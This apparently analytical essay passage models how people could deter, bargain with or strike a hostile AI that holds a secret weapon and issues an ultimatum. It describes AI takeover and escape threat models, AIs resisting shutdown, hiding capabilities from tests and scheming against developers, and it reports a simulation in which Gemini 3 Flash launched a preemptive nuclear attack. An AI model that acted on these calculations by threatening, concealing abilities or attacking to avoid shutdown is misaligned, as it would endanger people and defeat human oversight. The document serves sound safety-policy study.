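Each superpower could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this discourages a first strike. Let f be the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons, V the gain if it does, D the loss from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. Striking first pays only if fV is greater than (1 − f)D + I, which means that V must exceed

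((1 − f)D + I)/f

With D at 100 and I at zero, V must exceed 900 when f is 0.1, but only about 11 when f is 0.9. Missiles hidden on submarines kept f low. An AI with a single weapon has no such reserve, so if people found the weapon, f could suddenly rise from 0.1 to 0.9. That gives people good reason to look for the weapon, but if the AI learned they were close to finding it, the AI might use it while it still could.

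The stakes are also unequal. An AI could restart from a surviving copy if it had the hardware, but people who are killed can't be brought back. On the other hand, the AI can't yet keep running without people, and people could manage without its data centers, although with a lot of disruption.

Goldstein expects AIs and people to have few recognized limits between them, which would also make it harder to protect civilians. In 1962 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and not its civilians, which would give the enemy a strong reason to spare American cities. People could not offer an AI the same exchange, because it has no cities, and any copy of it might be taking part in the fighting. Its data centers may also be in human cities, where attacking them would kill the people the attack was meant to protect.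 Building them away from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for MAIM, would also help with this.

Goldstein illustrates the difficulty with a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If the other side shows restraint with probability y, restraint is worth 0.4y and total war is worth 0.3y + 0.1(1 − y), so restraint is better only when y is above 0.5. Two human armies can often reach that level of confidence from custom and past wars, but people and an AI would have neither.

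One way to create such limits, which Goldstein takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster. This would not work well against a weapon that does all its harm at once, since the AI couldn't attack one city at a time. But people could use a price list for smaller offenses, for example by announcing that they would switch off 1% of the AI's chips for each act of sabotage and switch them back on when the sabotage stopped. People have an advantage here because they can hurt the AI a little at a time and it can't do the same to them. However, the AI might take the first 1% as the start of a complete shutdown, which would be dangerous.

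The two sides would also decide at different speeds. Kennedy had days to consider what to do about the missiles in Cuba. An AI could work through thousands of possible responses while a government was still arranging a meeting, and it might mistake an ordinary delay for a refusal or preparation for an attack. Officials who tried to keep up would make more mistakes. It would be safer to tell the AI beforehand how long a reply would take.

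### Why the threat needs a promise of restraint

Threatening an AI does little to deter it if it expects people to destroy it however it behaves. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be, using a model in which an AI earns one unit of reward in each time step until people shut it down. The AI values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's. It can instead take over by giving up a fixed amount of reward once, and takeover always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown.

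If the chance of shutdown is s per step, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − s)) steps of reward to the AI. Taking over is worth 99 steps minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover. When s is 1%, cooperating is worth 50.25 steps, so the AI takes over if it would lose less than 48.75 steps of reward in the takeover.

Saklakov assumes that the takeover succeeds, but an AI that depends on people could not count on that. The last column of the table shows the case where an attack may fail and leave the AI with nothing, but the AI loses nothing if it succeeds.

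| Chance of shutdown per step if the AI cooperates | Highest cost it would pay for a certain takeover | Chance of success above which it would attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 49 | 51% |
| 10% | 90 | 9% |
| 50% | 97 | 2% |

At a 0.1% risk of shutdown, the AI would attack only if it was almost sure to win. At 10%, it would attack even if it expected to lose nine times out of ten. An adviser should therefore avoid answering an ultimatum with general warnings that the AI will eventually be shut down. These warnings raise *a*, although the people who make them probably think they raise *q*.

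People could instead say exactly what would lead them to strike and what they would leave alone. *Extinction Attacks* suggests making it known that people would delete the weights of any AI that attempts a mass attack. That would deter an AI only if it expected people to keep its weights otherwise. People could promise to store the weights even if they had to switch the AI off for some other reason, so that it would still have something to lose by attacking.

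*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reports Totschnig's argument that AI and humanity will each become able to eliminate the other, and that both would gain more from cooperation than from dominance. Totschnig concludes that humanity should surrender first if the chance that the AI wants to cooperate is above a fairly moderate threshold. But people would have good reason to think that chance was low if the AI had secretly acquired a devastating weapon and threatened them with it. A smaller first step, such as publicly calling off a planned deletion, would risk much less and might still lower *a*.

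### The pressure to strike first

Even if neither side wants to attack, each may fear that the other will. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side considers what the other fears. If people who fear the AI's weapon move soldiers closer to the data centers, the AI has more reason to expect a strike and prepares its weapon. People who notice this then have more reason to strike.

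In one of his simulated crises, Payne told AI models that they might be about to suffer a nuclear attack. Gemini 3 Flash launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one game, reasoning that "the window for preemptive action is closing." In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable, held back on the first turn, and eventually won. Neither model had anything real to lose, but the difference suggests that an AI's response to pressure to strike first would depend on the AI as well as on the situation.

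False alarms make the problem worse. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling points out that a warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or an attacking plane for a seagull. For a given budget, making one mistake less likely usually makes the other more likely. An AI watching for a strike would face the same trade-off each time it had to judge whether a data center's loss of power was an attack.

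The two sides could reduce this risk without trusting each other much. Schelling argues in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), a reprinted Cold War essay, that enemies can cooperate to prevent surprise attacks without giving up their own defenses. People could tell the AI about planned maintenance and keep a channel open for questions about power cuts. In return, they could ask it to disconnect any automatic trigger, although they might not be able to check that it had.

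### Keeping AI dependent on people

If an AI can't run without people, killing them harms it even if nobody decides to retaliate. In the concession test, *q* is then close to 1, because the attack automatically harms the AI, and *a* can stay near zero. No threat to bomb data centers could combine a high *q* with a low *a* so well. The AI's dependence on people would also still deter it if its attack would kill the officials who were supposed to order a strike.

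*Extinction Attacks* proposes preserving this dependence through measures such as making the AI supply chain rely more on human labor, keeping data centers on the public grid, and monitoring chips so that no large cluster goes undetected. A longer supply chain strengthens the protection. If keeping an AI running for decades takes 100 specialized groups of workers, and each has an independent 97% chance of still functioning after an attack, the chance that all 100 still function is only about 5%.

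Human work protects people only if it is hard to replace. A technician who presses a button whenever the instruction appears on a screen provides little protection, because an AI could use a simple robot or a frightened survivor instead. In the debate Asterisk published, Cotra guessed that today's AIs need tens of millions of people. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group the AI had coerced or won over could be enough. She would like someone to estimate how many people AIs need and track the number over time.

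Deliberately keeping data centers dependent on human technicians would be expensive. Human repairs are slower than automated ones, and some of the work is dangerous. If this requirement kept 2% of the world's AI chips idle, the loss would equal about 300,000 H100s, based on the stock in January 2026. A company or country that accepted this loss could fall behind one that didn't.

Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own production as soon as AIs can do the work, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay this by more than a couple of years. Lee, by contrast, told Asterisk that the chance of AIs becoming fully self-sufficient within twenty years was below 10%, because robots will probably go on doing most of a job while people do the small part that robots can't. If he is right, AIs could depend on people for a long time even without a policy to preserve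 that dependence.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, combines dependence and threats in one model. Let x be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the AI's independence, from 0 to 1, and k the damage people could do to it as a fraction of what it can produce. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them that share only if

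x < 1 − θ + k

If x is 0.2 and k is 0.05, the right side is 0.55 when θ is 0.5, so people have plenty of leverage. When θ reaches 0.9, the right side falls to 0.15 and they no longer have enough. The threat also weakens as the AI's output grows. If people can destroy 10 units of output, k is 0.1 for an AI that produces 100 units and 0.01 for one that produces 1,000. The model doesn't show that people must lose their leverage, because Mohseni assumes rather than derives that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable.

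Mohseni also shows that suppliers have leverage only if the AI can't get the same thing elsewhere. If one country required human operators and a neighboring country didn't, an AI could arrange to run in the neighboring country. An agreement among the few companies that make advanced chips would be harder to avoid, but it would give those companies power over everyone else as well as over the AI.

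Depending on people does little to restrain an AI that expects to be deleted anyway. It also doesn't stop an AI from making threats, which may still work if people aren't sure the AI understands how much it needs them.

### Signs that the threat is failing

Counter-deterrence should work best against an AI that needs large amounts of hardware for many years and can't rebuild it alone. People must be able to find most of that hardware, and the AI must expect to keep running if it complies. The threat should also be tied to a clear act, such as using the weapon. Even then, it is better at preventing an attack than at stopping a series of small demands.

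Some changes would show that these conditions are disappearing:

| Sign | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|
| Chips missing from inventories, or large unexplained power use | Hidden computing power could survive a strike, which lowers D |
| Data centers with their own power and fuel supply | The AI depends less on the grid workers it would kill |
| Robots that repair servers and other robots | The AI could recover without people, which lowers D |
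| Hospitals, banks or armies that can't work without the AI | People are less likely to strike, which lowers q |
| Open preparations to delete the AI whatever it does | The AI has less reason to hold back, because *a* rises |

Most of these signs have ordinary explanations. Companies build private power plants because connecting to the grid takes a long time, and they automate repairs to save money. But an AI would benefit from a private plant whatever the company's reason for building it, so an adviser should count it as a sign even if nothing suggests a plot.

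Capability tests are a less reliable warning. Mohseni finds that if people say they will halt any AI that scores above some level, a capable AI has a reason to hide its ability, even if it means no harm. It hides when it would lose less than (1 − h)V by doing so, where h is the chance that testers catch it and V is what it gains by continuing to run. If V is 50 and h is 0.6, it would accept any loss below 20 to stay hidden. Raising h to 0.95 would lower that limit to 2.5. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both what AI can do and how much of the labor, chips and power it needs still comes from people.

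## Choosing between conceding, refusing, stalling and striking

People who receive an ultimatum from an AI can concede, refuse, stall, or strike its hardware. An adviser can compare these options by estimating the expected loss from each. The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source or a historical event.

Suppose *C* is 30 and *D* is 100. People think there is a 70% chance that the weapon exists and works (*w*), and a 50% chance that the AI would use a working weapon if they refused (*e*), so *q* is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. They think there is a 10% chance that the harm follows even if they concede (*a*).

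A strike has a 60% chance of disabling the AI before it can respond. If the strike fails and the weapon works, the AI uses it with 90% probability. Whatever the outcome, people lose services worth 10. If they stall instead, they make small concessions worth 8 while they build defenses that reduce D to 60.

| Option | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 30 + 0.1 × 100 | 40 |
| Strike | 10 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 | 35.2 |
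| Refuse | 0.35 × 100 | 35 |
| Stall | 8 + 0.35 × 60 | 29 |

Stalling looks best here, but only because it gives people time to build defenses. If the AI would also wait several months after a refusal, people could refuse, build the same defenses and keep the 8.

### What would change the answer

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value used | Change needed | New best option |
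|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weapon works (w) | 0.7 | Below 0.4 | Refuse |
| Chance that the AI uses a working weapon after a refusal (e) | 0.5 | Below 0.29 | Refuse |
| The same chance (e) | 0.5 | Above 0.65 | Strike |
| Loss from conceding (C) | 30 | Below 19 | Concede |
| Harm without defenses (D), if defenses still remove 40% | 100 | Above 200 | Concede |
| Harm with defenses | 60 | Above 77 | Refuse |
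| Cost of the small concessions | 8 | Above 14 | Refuse |
| Chance that a strike succeeds | 0.6 | Above 0.70 | Strike |
| Services lost in a strike | 10 | Below 3.8 | Strike |

If the deadline left no time to stall, a strike would be the best option once its chance of success passed about 60%. That chance is easy to overestimate. In the earlier example of an attack on ten sites, a 30% chance of a hidden copy lowered the chance of eliminating the AI from 60% to 42%. At 42%, a strike has an expected loss of about 46.5, the worst of the four options. But good backup systems that cut the loss of services from 10 to 2 would lower the expected loss from a strike to 27.2, less than that from stalling.

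A better promise from the AI would not make conceding the best option. Even if *a* were zero, humanity would lose 30 by conceding and 29 by stalling. For conceding to be best, the AI would have to ask for less or have a much more destructive weapon.

### Common errors

An adviser who ignores *a* is in effect trusting the AI, which has done nothing to earn that trust. The adviser will put the loss from conceding at 30 instead of 40, so conceding will look better than refusing.

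Treating C as fixed causes a similar mistake when people stall. The loss from the small concessions is 8 only if they stay small. A 25% chance that they end with people granting the whole demand adds 0.25 × 30, or 7.5, and raises the loss from stalling to 36.5. Stalling is worse than refusing once that chance passes 20%.

The exact numbers are also unreliable because w and e are guesses, so the gap between 35 and 35.2 means nothing. Suppose an adviser can say only that w is between 0.5 and 0.9, and e between 0.3 and 0.7.

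| Option | Both at their lowest | Original estimates | Both at their highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Strike | 28 | 35.2 | 42.4 |
| Refuse | 15 | 35 | 63 |
| Stall | 17 | 29 | 45.8 |

Refusing is best in the first column and conceding in the last, so these estimates alone can't settle the question. But an adviser can also compare how far each choice could fall short of the best one. In these three cases, stalling is never more than about 6 worse, while striking can be 13 worse, refusing 23 and conceding 25. People can also stop stalling if they learn something new, but they can't undo a strike or easily take back chips they have delivered.

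### When stalling backfires

Stalling helps only if people's defenses improve faster than the AI's position. Suppose the defenses take five months to build. Meanwhile, the AI becomes less dependent on people, and e rises. If e reaches 0.7 by then, the loss from stalling is 8 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 60, or 37.4, and people would have done better to refuse at the start. Stalling breaks even with refusing if e rises by about 3 percentage points a month.

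The AI may also be willing to wait, since it can still attack later. If it uses the time to build robots or find more computing power, both sides are stalling, and the side that improves faster benefits. Goldstein cites research on human wars suggesting that a rapid shift in power leaves the declining side less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach a settlement. People should therefore stall only with concessions that leave the AI as dependent on them as before.

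The figure of 29 also assumes that the AI does nothing until the defenses are ready. But the AI might realize that people are stalling and treat this as a refusal while D is still 100. People would then lose the 8 on top of the expected loss from refusing, for a total of 43. With these numbers, stalling is still better than refusing as long as the chance that the AI reacts this way is below about 43%.

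Delay can make a strike more attractive too. Suppose people use the five months to find more of the AI's hardware, which raises a strike's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8. With D down to 60, they would lose about 17.6 by striking, or 25.6 including the concessions already made, compared with 29 from stalling alone. But an AI that expects people to negotiate only until they are ready to strike has less reason to negotiate and more reason to use its weapon early.

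### Defenses as denial

Defenses that reduce D are a form of denial, and they make refusing more attractive relative to conceding. In the example, each 10-point reduction in D lowers the loss from refusing by 3.5 and the loss from conceding by only 1. If people had built the defenses before the ultimatum arrived, the loss from refusing would be 21, and they would have no need to stall.

How much any defense would help depends on the weapon. The COVID-19 pandemic involved no ultimatum, but it is a useful recent test of how quickly people can protect themselves from mass harm:

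- **Early detection.** Health authorities in the Chinese city of Wuhan publicly reported the outbreak on December 31, 2019, weeks after the first known patients fell ill.
- **Protective equipment.** In March 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks. Officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion masks in a year of severe pandemic.
- **Rapid countermeasures.** Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine almost eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, later set a goal of 100 days and sought $3.5 billion for a five-year plan.

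Even 100 days would be too slow for an ultimatum with a 60-day deadline, so people would mostly have to rely on what they had already stored or built. A few countries have built shelters for most of their people. Finland has places for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, and Switzerland has places for nearly everyone. But a shelter helps only if people have enough warning to reach it and it keeps the harm out.

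*Extinction Attacks* suggests another benefit of preparing for ordinary disasters. If people respond well to a threat unrelated to AI, an AI has more reason to expect a strong response to an attack. A slow or disorganized response would presumably give it less reason to expect one.

### Checking the threat and deciding who answers

Governments could agree in advance on what proof to ask for, which experts would judge it, and how to confirm who sent a message. In the worked example, however, a perfect test of whether the weapon exists is worth little. People would stall if the weapon was real and refuse if it wasn't, so the test would only save them the small concessions in the 30% of cases where there was no weapon, which is worth 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. Information about the AI's hardware could be worth more. If it raised the chance of a successful strike from 0.6 to 0.8 at the start, the loss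 from striking would fall to 22.6, which is 6.4 less than the loss from stalling.

Someone must also have the authority to act on the answer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that the people who can talk to an AI may be unable to give it what it wants. For example, a safety group can't promise it a developer's computing power, nor can a developer make commitments on behalf of future governments. One reader added that governments would take "an extremely grim view" of individuals who negotiated with an AI known to be hostile.

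It would help to decide in advance who may talk to the AI, who may grant small concessions and who may order a strike. In the five-month example, defenses lower D by 8 points each month. If officials spent the first month arguing about who was in charge, D would fall only to 68, and the loss from stalling would rise from 29 to 31.8.

### Standing offers

People could also make threats less attractive by giving AIs a peaceful way to get some of what they want. *Extinction Attacks* argues that people should try to keep deal-making the AI's best option indefinitely. An AI that instead gains power gradually becomes more likely to succeed if it attacks later, and one that learns to pursue its goals in secret is practicing the skills it would need to prepare an attack.

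Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes humans and AIs toward conflict. The law treats an AI as its developer's property. If the AI's goals differ from the developer's, the developer has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. The developer gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, while everyone shares the risk that the AI retaliates. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace to conflict.

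Salib and Goldstein think that neither threatening AIs with punishment nor promising not to shut them down would work. Punishment deters little if AIs already expect to be shut down. The promise would be hard to believe because people may change their minds as AIs become more capable, and it would make AIs safer only at humans' expense.

They would instead give AIs the contract and property rights discussed earlier, along with the right to sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't conscious and their goals can conflict with people's. Peace would depend on many small, enforceable trades, such as computing power for a new medical treatment. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit after a breach.

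In the earlier example, a hidden AI would gain 50 if people gave in to its threat and lose 20 if they refused, so it should make the threat if it thinks the chance that they will give in is above 29%. If it also had a standing offer worth 10, which it would lose by threatening anyone, the threshold would rise to 30/70, or about 43%. The offer makes more difference to an AI facing deletion, which would lose only 2 if people refused. Its threshold would rise from about 4% to 23%. A policy of never conceding does little to deter such an AI, so an offer that it could still benefit from after deletion, such as a payment to a cause it cares about, would be an important further deterrent.

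The necessary payment depends on how the AI feels about risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI simply wants as many resources as possible, people would have to offer it more than half of everything. The paper therefore proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last, for example with the utility function

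u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x)

where x is the AI's wealth in dollars. (The e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) Even if this AI thought there was only a 51% chance that people would pay, a promise of about $394 would be enough to stop it from rebelling. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day.

The same method works for an ultimatum. Suppose the AI thinks its threat has a 30% chance of success and that people have a 50% chance of keeping their promise. If a failed threat would leave it with nothing, an offer of about $92 would be enough for it to prefer the offer to making the threat. An AI that weighed only expected gains would need an offer worth 60% of what it would gain from a successful threat.

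Training may not produce this caution when the stakes are very high. Developers can test an AI with bets of up to $100,000, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world. The paper reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over to very high stakes substantially but imperfectly. An AI that has secretly acquired a weapon and issued an ultimatum probably hasn't learned this caution, so the training is mainly a way to prevent threats.

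### Whether an AI would trust an offer

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on hostile AIs with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. These AIs have little to lose by making a deal, because better models will soon replace them. In return for payment, one might admit that its goals differ from its developer's, stop sabotaging safety research, or reveal security flaws and the signals that AIs use to collude. It might also expose a more dangerous AI before that AI acquired a weapon. Redwood Research suggests putting the payment in a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, and holding most of it back until people could check that the AI had kept its side of the deal.

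The AI would still have reason to doubt the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that humans have a lot of control over what an AI sees. Researchers also routinely put models in invented situations, so a real offer may look like another test. Large promises are especially hard to believe. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives the example of offering an AI half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that people will keep the promise, and the AI halves the value again because it can't trust its evidence, the offer is worth only about an eighth of those resources. That might deter an AI whose takeover attempt would have a 10% chance of success, but not one with much better odds.

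Small, immediate payments avoid much of this problem. A developer can build a record of making them, and paying may cost less than faking evidence of payment. *A taxonomy of barriers* similarly favors deals that both sides can complete and check quickly. Such deals work for evidence of misbehavior, but not for a promise never to attack, which can't be checked quickly.

There is a little experimental evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks instead of deceiving its developer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that when they offered a deal that included up to $4,000 for causes the model chose, it accepted more than 75% of the time. They made the donation. But the money changed its behavior no more than the chance to take its objection directly to Fish did. The experiment used an old model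 that had no weapon, so it is weak evidence of what would satisfy an AI that had one. It does suggest that a channel for complaints may be worth trying before a large payment.

### Whether offers reward threats

A badly designed offer could encourage the behavior it is meant to prevent. Transformer gives the example of paying an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it has schemed against its developer. The AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Paying an AI to surrender a weapon could likewise give other AIs a reason to build one.

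The standing offer in the earlier calculation avoids this because the AI gets it for behaving well and loses it by making a threat. The AI doesn't get more for having a weapon. The offer also partly meets an objection in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, which advises against threatening or punishing AIs at all. Withdrawing a reward is milder than destroying an AI's hardware, although an AI that had come to rely on the reward might not see much difference.

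The hard case is an AI that already has a weapon. If people offer it nothing for giving up the weapon, the AI may keep the weapon or use it. If they reward it generously, later AIs will learn that weapons are valuable. As a compromise, people could promise to store the AI's weights rather than delete them if it gave up the weapon, but reserve computing power and property for AIs that had never made a threat. The AI might reject those terms, and people would then have to choose again between conceding, refusing, stalling and striking.
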